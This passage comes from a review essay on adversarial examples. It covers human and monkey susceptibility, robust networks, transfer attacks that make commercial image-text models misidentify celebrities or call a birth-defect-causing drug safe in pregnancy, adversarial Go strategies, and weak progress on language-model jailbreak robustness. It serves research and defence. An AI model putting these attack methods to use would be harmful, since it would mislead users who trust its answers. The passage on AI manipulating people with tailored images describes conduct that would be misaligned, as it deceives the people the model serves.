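3. So networks do it by a different and more fragile method.

The first premise, that human vision lacks this weakness, also matters to the geometric view, because some of its theorems would apply to people too. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) suggests that if the brain does have the weakness, it may be better to design systems that stay secure even though their classifiers are not robust.

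### Brief glimpses

Elsayed's team could not inspect the workings of a brain, so they relied on transfer from neural networks. They gave each of ten networks a new first layer that blurred the image roughly as the eye does, then made perturbations that fooled all ten at once. The ℓ∞ limit was 32/255, eight times the usual limit for ImageNet. Thirty-eight people saw each photograph for about 70 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

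People made more mistakes on the altered photographs than on photographs with the same perturbation added upside down. Flipping the perturbation keeps the amount of noise the same but breaks its match with the picture, and the flipped perturbation barely changed the answers of two test networks. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong labels, such as "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane that had been altered towards "dog". They chose the label the attack was aimed at more than half the time, so the perturbations did more than make the pictures harder to see.

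The effect was modest. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same design and number of people, probably using the same data. People's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the adversarial perturbations than with the flipped ones. By contrast, the attacks of Elsayed and colleagues succeeded 57% to 89% of the time against networks that had not been used to create them.

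When Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit for classifying photographs of cats and dogs, people got 13.5% of those with adversarial perturbations wrong, compared with 8.9% of those with flipped perturbations. The researchers concede that perturbations this large may simply cover details that people need to identify the animal.

### Small perturbations and unlimited time

Their main experiments avoided both problems by using limits from 2/255 to 16/255 and letting people look for as long as they liked. Each person saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and chose which looked more like, for example, a cat. The table shows how far the share of choices that matched the networks' answer exceeded 50%, averaged over the limits, as a 95% confidence interval.

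| People | One version | Other version | Bias, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 389 | A cat, altered to seem more cat-like to networks | The same cat, altered to seem less cat-like | 3 to 5 |
| 396 | Another object, altered towards "cat" | The same object, with the perturbation mirrored | 5 to 7 |
| 389 | Another object, altered towards "cat" | The same object, altered towards "truck" | 5 to 7 |

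The last experiment is the most convincing. People were sometimes asked which version looked more like a cat, and sometimes which looked more like a truck. Their choices changed with the question, so they were not just picking the sharper or less distorted picture.

At 2/255, half the usual ImageNet limit, people chose the networks' answer for 52% of image pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A network that had not been used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. The researchers could detect the difference between people's choices and guessing only because hundreds of people made many choices.

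This kind of bias is very different from the confident switch to a wrong answer that makes adversarial examples a problem. Both pictures might show an omelette, and nobody has to believe that either shows a cat. Because the visible object doesn't help people choose between the pictures, even a very weak influence can affect their choice. When people had to classify a single altered picture, they made few errors even with perturbations of 16/255. The first premise is therefore false if it means that the perturbations have no effect on people, but these experiments support it if it means that people still recognise the object.

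Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, drew a more worrying lesson in a talk, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*. If optimised images can influence people as well as networks, AI might learn to manipulate people with material tailored to each person. The experiments only weakly support this fear, because participants had almost no other reason to choose one option over the other.

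The results suggest that people and networks share some sensitivity to faint patterns. In a further experiment, people compared perturbations from a convolutional network with those from a transformer. They more often judged the transformer's version to be closer to the target class, and its perturbations tended to follow the edges of objects. At least some of the patterns that Ilyas and colleagues called non-robust may therefore slightly influence people too.

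### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people could predict how a network would label a strange image. Many of the images were abstract patterns, rather than altered photographs, that a network had confidently labelled as objects. One was a round golden blob that AlexNet labelled a bagel. When people chose between AlexNet's label and a random one, they picked AlexNet's 74% of the time.

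People also did better than chance when choosing from all 48 labels. Zhou and Firestone reported that about 90% of participants agreed with the network at above-chance rates, but Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, showed that this figure is misleading. Someone guessing among 48 labels for 48 images would match the network about once. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing, plus half of those with exactly one, so 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing. On average, participants matched the network on only about 10% of the images, compared with 2% for guessing, and none of the 335 participants matched it on half the images.

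Even this modest agreement depended on the choice of labels. The network labelled one picture of a fluorescent orange curve "volcano". With random alternatives, that may be the only label that suggests something orange and glowing. Dujmović and colleagues instead offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which fit the curve about as well. Across ten images with four labels each, agreement fell from 49.8% with random alternatives to 28.5% with closely competing ones, where guessing would give 25%. The network, choosing from all thousand ImageNet labels, was more than 99% confident in its label.

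How often people agreed with the network also depended on the choice of image. For each of ten labels, the researchers compared the pattern that people thought most like the object with the one people thought least like it. Agreement was well above chance for the first set and below chance for the second, although the network was equally confident about both. Agreement was no better than chance for new images the researchers generated that resembled television static.

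These experiments show that people can sometimes see why a network gave an answer, but not that people would have given the same answer. The experiments have little bearing on tiny perturbations, because Zhou and Firestone chose visible patterns. They doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda.

### An unfair comparison

Researchers attack a network by computing gradients through it. They cannot do this with a brain, so people have been tested only on perturbations designed for other systems.

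Testing a system only with perturbations made for another network can make it look secure when it is vulnerable. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 86.0% accurate against perturbations made for a normally trained copy, but only 45.8% accurate against perturbations made for the network itself. Researchers can run only the first kind of test on people, so people's resistance to perturbations made for ordinary networks is weak evidence that they would resist perturbations made for them.

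Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, came closer to a direct attack on a brain. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing that helps to recognise objects. The experiment repeated the same steps over six days:

1. Use a network as a model of the recording sites.
2. Run PGD on the model to find, for each site, the perturbation that should change its activity most.
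3. Show the monkey the original and altered images, and record the real activity.
4. Retrain the model on these recordings, and attack again the next day.

A site's sensitivity is how far the perturbation moved its response, divided by the response's usual variation between photographs. Units near the output of an ordinary network were about ten times as sensitive as the monkey's sites, but units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the monkey's sites. The monkey's true sensitivity could be higher than measured, because the model was imperfect and the attacks were still improving. At the smallest perturbation limit, the attacks' effect grew 2.7-fold between the second and sixth days.

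The perturbations were small even by the standards of research on networks. A perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 1 is smaller than changing one pixel from black to white, which has a length of 1.73. In a separate test, people could tell whether two images differed by such a perturbation only 51% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With perturbations slightly longer than 2.5, the kind of object that a site normally responded to least could produce as strong a response as the kind it normally responded to most.

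Guo and colleagues asked how vision could seem so robust when individual neurons are so sensitive. Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, replied that there is no paradox. The brain may recognise a dog from the combined activity of many neurons, so changing one neuron's response need not change what the animal sees. The monkey in the experiment only had to look at a fixed point, so nobody knows whether it saw anything different.

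Later work makes this reply more plausible but less reassuring. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) used nearly invisible perturbations to control groups of up to ten neural sites in three monkeys. The perturbations could strongly raise the activity of one site and leave its neighbours almost unchanged, which shows how an image could fool one neuron with little effect on the rest. They could also push the group towards a combined pattern chosen in advance, although less strongly than the model predicted. Spreading information over many neurons may therefore protect less than it seems to. Ten sites are still a tiny sample of those involved in recognising an object, and these experiments also did not test what the monkeys saw.

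### Robust networks as guides to human mistakes

Another way around the missing gradients is to attack a network that responds more like people do. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used PGD on ordinary and adversarially trained networks to alter photographs, then showed each result to people for 200 milliseconds. The 119 participants chose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab.

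Perturbations made with an ordinary network hardly affected people. With the same ℓ2 limit of 30, perturbations made with a robust network led people to choose a category other than the original about 90% of the time. When the attack aimed at a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. The 90% rate hardly changed for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so it did not depend on a very brief glimpse. To make as many errors as another robust network, people needed perturbations about twice as large in ℓ2 norm.

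This is the clearest evidence that people have adversarial examples of some kind, and it shows that earlier studies looked for them with the wrong networks. It is less clear whether the changes count as small. A perturbation of length 30 is small compared with the typical distance of about 130 between two ImageNet photographs, and random noise of that length does not stop people recognising objects. But it is about five times the maximum length of 6.1 allowed by the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255. Spread evenly, it changes every pixel value by about 20 brightness steps out of 255.

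A perturbation of that size lets an attacker paste in a new object. Tramèr and colleagues turned a goldfinch into a pineapple with a perturbation of length only 19. Guo and colleagues had made the same criticism of the experiment with brief glimpses, which allowed perturbations of length up to 48.7. A person who reports a dog after such a change may be describing the new picture correctly.

Pasting does not fully explain the result, however. When Gaziv and colleagues blended each photograph with a picture from the target category, people's answers hardly changed, even when the change had a length of 30. Changes generated with the robust network began to have a clear effect at a length of about 9, which is still above the usual limit. The results therefore show that people's category boundaries are closer to ordinary photographs than researchers had assumed, but not that they are as close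 as an ordinary network's.

Other evidence also suggests that people and robust networks make some of the same errors. Bartoldson and colleagues found that many images that fooled their best network also misled people, and they argue that making networks more human-like will not solve the problem.

It may eventually be possible to attack a particular person's vision by training a network to imitate that person and then attacking the network. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated almost 20,000 ambiguous digits, collected answers from 246 people, and trained a separate network to imitate each person. These networks predicted their own person's answers about five percentage points better than a network trained on the whole group, and accuracy improved for all but five people. The researchers then used pairs of these networks to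 generate digits that the two people were likely to read differently. These digits were ambiguous from the start, so the method has not shown that a tiny change can make someone misread a clear one.

### Is it the same task?

The second premise is only roughly true. A network must assign one of its labels to every image, even if the image is meaningless. People can say that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking that it is a dog. Zhou and Firestone suggest that a network might make the same distinction if it could, in which case some of its strangest answers result from having to choose a label. This explanation works better for abstract patterns than for the panda, because the correct label for the panda was available and the network chose a different one.

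People and networks also receive different information. A network receives exact pixel values, whereas a person views a screen with eyes that see sharply only near the centre of view. Some perturbations are too small to change any pixel on the screen. Zhou and Firestone argue that people's failure to notice these reflects the limits of eyes and displays more than the way people recognise objects.

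Dujmović and colleagues argue that eyesight cannot be the main difference, because networks also make mistakes when someone changes an object's colours or turns it to an unusual angle, and people can easily see those changes. The monkey experiments also cast doubt on the eyesight explanation. Perturbations that people could barely detect still changed activity deep in the visual system, so the eye does not filter all of them out.

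People and networks also learn differently. Veerabadran and colleagues point out that people see a moving, three-dimensional world and use vision for many purposes, while most image classifiers learn only to label still pictures. The visual cortex also has many feedback connections that standard networks lack. Veerabadran and colleagues cite studies in which larger training sets, several simultaneous tasks or feedback connections made networks more robust. If differences like these explain why people do better, the weakness comes from the networks' design and training and may be fixable.

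### Do robust networks see as people do?

If networks are fragile because they use the wrong method, making them robust might also make them classify images as people do. Some evidence supports this. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) tested people on images that had been altered greatly without changing a network's internal response. People's pattern of successes closely matched that of every network trained to resist ℓ2 attacks, but that of only some ordinary networks. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) used scans of brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and scenes, and found brain-like directions of sensitivity in robust networks but not standard ones. The link may also work in reverse. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* reports that training a network to match activity in the human visual cortex makes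 it more robust, especially when the activity comes from later stages of processing.

Other comparisons find no such similarity. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* compared nine robust networks with recordings from monkeys' visual cortex. Adversarial training had made the networks similar to one another, with a correlation of 0.69, but no more like the monkeys. Their average correlation with the monkeys was 0.27, slightly lower than for ordinary networks.

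Reznik and colleagues made a harder test for robust networks. They took four ImageNet networks, two convolutional and two transformers, and for each of the six possible pairs searched for images that the two networks labelled differently with high confidence. The search adjusted an image generator's inputs until, for instance, one network labelled the picture "lion" and the other "race car". They kept 1,008 images. Sixty people then chose between the two labels with no time limit, and ten of them judged each image.

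On images designed to make it disagree with another network, each network predicted people's choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The majority choice of the other nine people who saw an image predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even when all ten people agreed, the networks did no better than chance.

The networks' scores are low partly because the researchers chose images that two networks classify differently, such as one as a lion and the other as a race car. Whichever of the two answers a person gives, it matches only one of those networks. The four networks' scores therefore have to average about 50%, however human-like the networks are.

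But the design did not force every network to score 50%. Reznik and colleagues confirmed by simulation that a network could have scored about 86% if it had classified as people do. The networks it disagreed with would then have scored much lower. The result shows that none of the four networks was clearly closer to people than the others, but it does not measure how close they are in general.

A fairer test uses images designed to make other networks disagree. On these, the same four networks matched people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 more robust networks that had not been used to make the images. On average, these agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the 17 networks were a little over halfway from guessing to human agreement.

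Even this comparison may be slightly unfair to the networks, because the images were designed to divide four networks similar to these 17, and none were designed to divide the 60 people. Still, the gap of 14 percentage points is too large for ordinary differences between people to explain, and it appeared on images that people classified fairly consistently.

These findings are compatible with those of Gaziv and colleagues from 2023. Adversarial training controls a network's answers only close to its training photographs, so robust networks can share some of people's sensitivities there and still draw different boundaries between categories elsewhere, including among the generated images. In Reznik and colleagues' tests, the more robust of the 17 networks matched people's answers no more often than the others. All 17 were near the top of the ranking, so the tests do not rule out a difference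 between robust and ordinary networks, but they give no reason to expect that higher robust accuracy will bring a network's categories closer to people's.

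## Whether larger models and other kinds of AI share the weakness

Most of the experiments so far used image classifiers that choose one label from a fixed list. Today's most widely used AI models are far larger, learned from much broader data and answer in sentences. The competing explanations make different predictions about whether these models share the weakness. If high-dimensional geometry is the cause, a larger model stays vulnerable until it makes almost no errors. If the cause is faint patterns that predict the right answer, more data will not help much, because a larger model can learn those patterns too. If the cause is superposition, extra internal dimensions should help, unless the model uses them to represent more features. If the cause is that ordinary training never rewards robustness, scale should help only when the training includes attacks.

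### Image-text models

CLIP, which matches images with captions, learned from 400 million image-text pairs. Its perceptual manifolds nearly fill image space, and it is as easy to fool as a small classifier. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) attacked it with the two versions of PGD used in AutoAttack, and its accuracy fell from 76.6% to 0% at the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255.

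They then trained a similar model, ΔCLIP, on adversarial examples from the start, using about a billion captioned images from the web. Two earlier methods, FARE and TeCoA, had saved computing by briefly training the finished CLIP on attacked ImageNet pictures. The table compares the four models on ImageNet and on a set of photographs of different makes of car.

| Model | Adversarial training | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | Cars, clean | Cars, attacked |
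|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 76.6% | 0% | 79.4% | 0% |
| FARE | Brief, on ImageNet | 70.8% | 35.4% | 63.8% | 12.7% |
| TeCoA | Brief, on ImageNet | 74.9% | 42.5% | 37.8% | 8.5% |
| ΔCLIP | From the start, on web images | 74.8% | 60.0% | 91.7% | 88.0% |

The brief training gave some protection on ImageNet but very little on cars, and it made the models worse at recognising cars even without an attack. ΔCLIP did much better on both. It is also larger than the other three and learned from different images, so the adversarial training may not explain the whole difference. On satellite photographs, however, an attack cut ΔCLIP's accuracy from 37.8% to 5.0%, and CLIP's accuracy without an attack was 61.4%.

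The same pattern appears when a language model uses CLIP to process pictures. LLaVA, an open model that does this, answered 71.5% of questions about unaltered photographs correctly, but only 0.3% when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 4/255. With ΔCLIP in place of CLIP, it scored 59.6% under the same attack. At 8/255 it scored 41.1%. Further adversarial training of the combined system raised this to 52.4%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by about five percentage points.

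Adversarial training of the combined system works only if the image part is already robust. When Wang and colleagues tried it on LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, the model stopped working altogether. Malik, Naseer and Khan (*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, 2026) likewise found that adversarial training lowered accuracy on both clean and attacked pictures.

Malik and colleagues also asked which robust image networks keep their robustness when connected to a language model. Networks trained adversarially on captioned web images kept it, while those trained only on ImageNet kept much less. They concluded that scale alone is not enough and that the adversarial training has to involve language. However, their comparison does not separate the effect of language from that of scale, because the networks trained on captions had also seen far more images.

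One proposed defence for ordinary models, which requires less computation than making them robust, is to alter each image at random before the model processes it. In a test, this raised accuracy under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models. But the attacker did not know about the random changes, and earlier defences of this kind failed against attackers who did.

### Tests on current commercial models

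Companies do not publish the weights of their strongest models, so outside researchers have to make adversarial images using public models and see whether they transfer. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used three public versions of CLIP to alter photographs so that other models would describe a different scene, chosen by the attacker. They tested the images on ten leading commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, without querying any of them while making the images. With an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255, the attack's success rate averaged 77.1% and ranged from 62.3% to 85.7% across the ten models.

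That limit is four times the usual one for ImageNet. On six of the models, the average success rate fell from 81.4% at 16/255 to 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255. Another AI model judged success by comparing the description of the altered photograph with a description of the chosen scene, and it accepted partial matches. The damage is clearer on ordinary questions about photographs, where the six models' average score fell from 60.7% to 16.1%.

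These success rates depend on the attack as much as on the model. With the same three versions of CLIP, a method published in 2025 succeeded against GPT-5.4 only 29.1% of the time, compared with 77.2% for the new method. Anyone who ran only the older attack would have thought GPT-5.4 fairly robust. An attacker with the model's weights could presumably do better still.

Newer models are not clearly harder to fool. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports attack success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on its successor, Claude 4.7. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the attacks are still improving. In October, *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reported a method that consistently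 outperformed earlier ones against both open and commercial models.

Older techniques are enough to cause serious mistakes in commercial AI models. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, deliberately used only methods known for about a decade. They altered photographs of ten celebrities, within a limit of 8/255, to make AI models mistake each celebrity for each of the others. Four commercial models failed to name the person shown in 84% to 96% of cases, and gave the name the researchers had chosen in 22% to 54%. Hiding a person's identity is evidently much easier than making a model mistake them for a particular other person.

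In another test, the researchers altered a photograph of an acne drug that causes birth defects to make models mistake it for a vitamin supplement for pregnant women. Five of six models said in every trial that the drug was safe to take during pregnancy. The researchers had to raise the limit to 32/255, probably because the models could read the name on the box. A model is harder to fool when the attacker has to change several kinds of evidence.

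Zhang and colleagues argue that such cases answer Gilmer and colleagues' complaint that attackers rarely need tiny perturbations. Someone who asks an AI model about a photograph has no reason to doubt the answer if the photograph looks normal, so this is a better example than the altered stop sign. The attacker still doesn't need the smallest possible change, because the person usually has no original to compare with and will accept anything that looks like an ordinary picture.

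Attacks made using CLIP can also fool commercial models that differ from it in size, design and training, so they are unlikely to depend on a quirk of CLIP's own weights. When Nie and colleagues magnified their perturbations, they could make out the contours of objects from the chosen scene. This fits the view that transferable attacks use patterns many models learn from similar data, but it does not show that people are insensitive to all of those patterns.

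### Ordinary reliability

A model can become very reliable on ordinary questions without becoming robust to attack. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured reliability with 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a group.

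Part of that fall is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The result still matters to anyone who wants to use a model unsupervised, because a model that scores 97% can still have a failure that recurs every day.

But a rising score on this exam is weak evidence that models are getting harder to attack, because the exam doesn't test adversarial robustness. Kelly and colleagues did look for failures: at least one of five models had to get each original question wrong at least once in four tries. But they wrote ordinary questions, and nobody adjusted the pictures pixel by pixel against a model. The exam samples inputs that a person might plausibly submit, whereas an attack searches for the worst input within a limit.

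The two kinds of failure overlap in visual perception. It accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in the exam, and letting the models reason for longer helped far less with these errors than with text.

### A superhuman Go program

The game of Go offers a way to test for the weakness outside image recognition. Two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo, a free program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, plays far better than any human.

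Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, though human amateurs could easily beat it. Its best strategy was to let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surround the ring. KataGo played as if the ring were safe until it was too late to save it, and so lost a large part of the board.

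More search did not remove the weakness. When KataGo examined ten million positions for every move, thousands of times more than it needs to be superhuman, it still lost 72% of the games. The opponent also won a few per cent of its games against two other strong programs it had never trained against. One of the researchers, a strong amateur player, learned the strategy from the game records and used it to beat top KataGo programs without a computer's help.

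Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*:

1. KataGo's developers had added positions from known attacks to its training.
2. The researchers alternated between training a new attacker and training KataGo to beat it, over many rounds.
3. They replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer and trained it from scratch.

Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but a newly trained attacker could still beat each defended program in most games. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were again variations on surrounding a ring, so the programs had learned to recognise particular examples of the trick but not the trick in general.

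Several common explanations for adversarial images cannot account for this failure in Go. The attacker is not limited to small perturbations, and every move is legal and visible. A person watching the game can see the ring being surrounded, so poor eyesight cannot be the reason people avoid the mistake. The rules decide who has won, so the correct answer is not open to dispute, whereas it can be when an attacked picture of a horse starts to look like a dog. The vision transformer also failed, which suggests that convolution is not to blame.

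KataGo is probably vulnerable to the ring strategy because it learned mainly by playing against itself, and a program that never tries the strategy gets little practice at stopping it. Adversarial training fills that gap only for the kinds of attack already found. For images, PGD generates new attacks fast enough to use throughout training, but in Go, finding one new strategy takes a long training run. The defender can therefore train against only a few, and the next attacker can look for another.

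This makes Go a discouraging example for systems that face inventive opponents, but it provides little evidence about tiny perturbations, because a program could resist every ring attack and still misread a slightly altered photograph.

### Size and reasoning in language models

Language models might be harder to fool because there is nothing halfway between two words, so an attacker cannot move each word slightly in the direction of a gradient. Howe and colleagues studied this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, with models from a few million to over ten billion parameters on tasks such as recognising spam.

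Larger models were not consistently more robust without adversarial training. When trained adversarially, they needed fewer adversarial examples than smaller models to reach a given level of robustness, although each example took more computing. Results for images were similar, in that CLIP's size and training data did not protect it, but adversarial training did protect ΔCLIP.

In Howe and colleagues' study, attack success rates also rose smoothly as attackers used more compute, against both ordinary and adversarially trained models. For every model tested, making attacks more effective took less compute than making the model correspondingly more robust. The researchers thought defenders might gain the advantage with much larger models, but they were extrapolating a trend well beyond the sizes they tested.

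A model can also use more computation on each answer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) let two reasoning models work for longer before answering while an attacker tried to mislead them. The attacker's success rate fell towards zero in many of the tests, though there were important exceptions. The models had no adversarial training for these tasks, so this is good evidence that robustness can improve as a side effect of greater ability.

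The benefit of more reasoning does not seem to extend to strong attacks on images. Nie and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five levels of reasoning effort, and more reasoning did not consistently help. Against GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded 64% of the time with no reasoning and 70% with a high level. A plausible explanation is that a model can detect a misleading text instruction by comparing it with the task, but if the image part of the model has already turned a photograph of a dog into something like a description of a market, the reasoning starts from that wrong description.

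### Is research on language models making progress?

Rando and colleagues argue that adversarial problems are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate for language models than they were for image classifiers. They warned in February 2025 that another decade of work "may fail to produce meaningful progress". The version of their paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML has a blunter title, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

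The argument that attacks are harder to define for language models is strong. An attack on an image classifier has a definite goal and a stated limit on how much the image can change. Someone attacking a language model may want a "harmful" answer, which has no formal definition, and may submit any text. Certified defences and adversarial training both depend on a stated limit, so neither carries over easily to language models.

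Evaluation is less reliable for the same reason. Researchers often use a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and this judge can be wrong or be fooled itself. Rando and colleagues point out that a defence could use the same judge internally to block bad answers, and would get a perfect score by definition. Companies also change their models without announcing it, so nobody can repeat an earlier test.

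Failed attacks are also weaker evidence of robustness for language models than for image classifiers. A white-box attack on an undefended image classifier almost always works, whatever the classifier's size. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, automated attacks on undefended language models often fall well short of 100% success, and skilled people do better. If an unlimited attack on an image classifier fails, the tester knows that the attack is faulty. With a language model, an unlimited attack can fail simply because the search is too hard, so a weak defence may look strong.

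The best evidence on the other side is that newer language models are harder to attack than older ones, and the experiments with longer reasoning support this. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be generally true. They argue that there has been progress against typical attacks but hardly any against the worst case, since people can still get most models to produce content that safety training is meant to prevent.

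The problems may also look harder because researchers chose harder ones. They could set a small, precise task for language models, such as resisting any change of up to three words, but most have preferred to study what real attackers might do, as Gilmer and colleagues had asked. Rando and colleagues want more work on precise tasks because they think a field that cannot solve those has little hope of solving vaguer ones.

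Their argument about measurement is more convincing than the title of the 2026 version. If nobody can reliably measure the robustness of language models, measurements cannot show a lack of progress. Where the task is precisely defined, as it is for attacks on the images given to LLaVA, adversarial training has produced a large and measurable gain.
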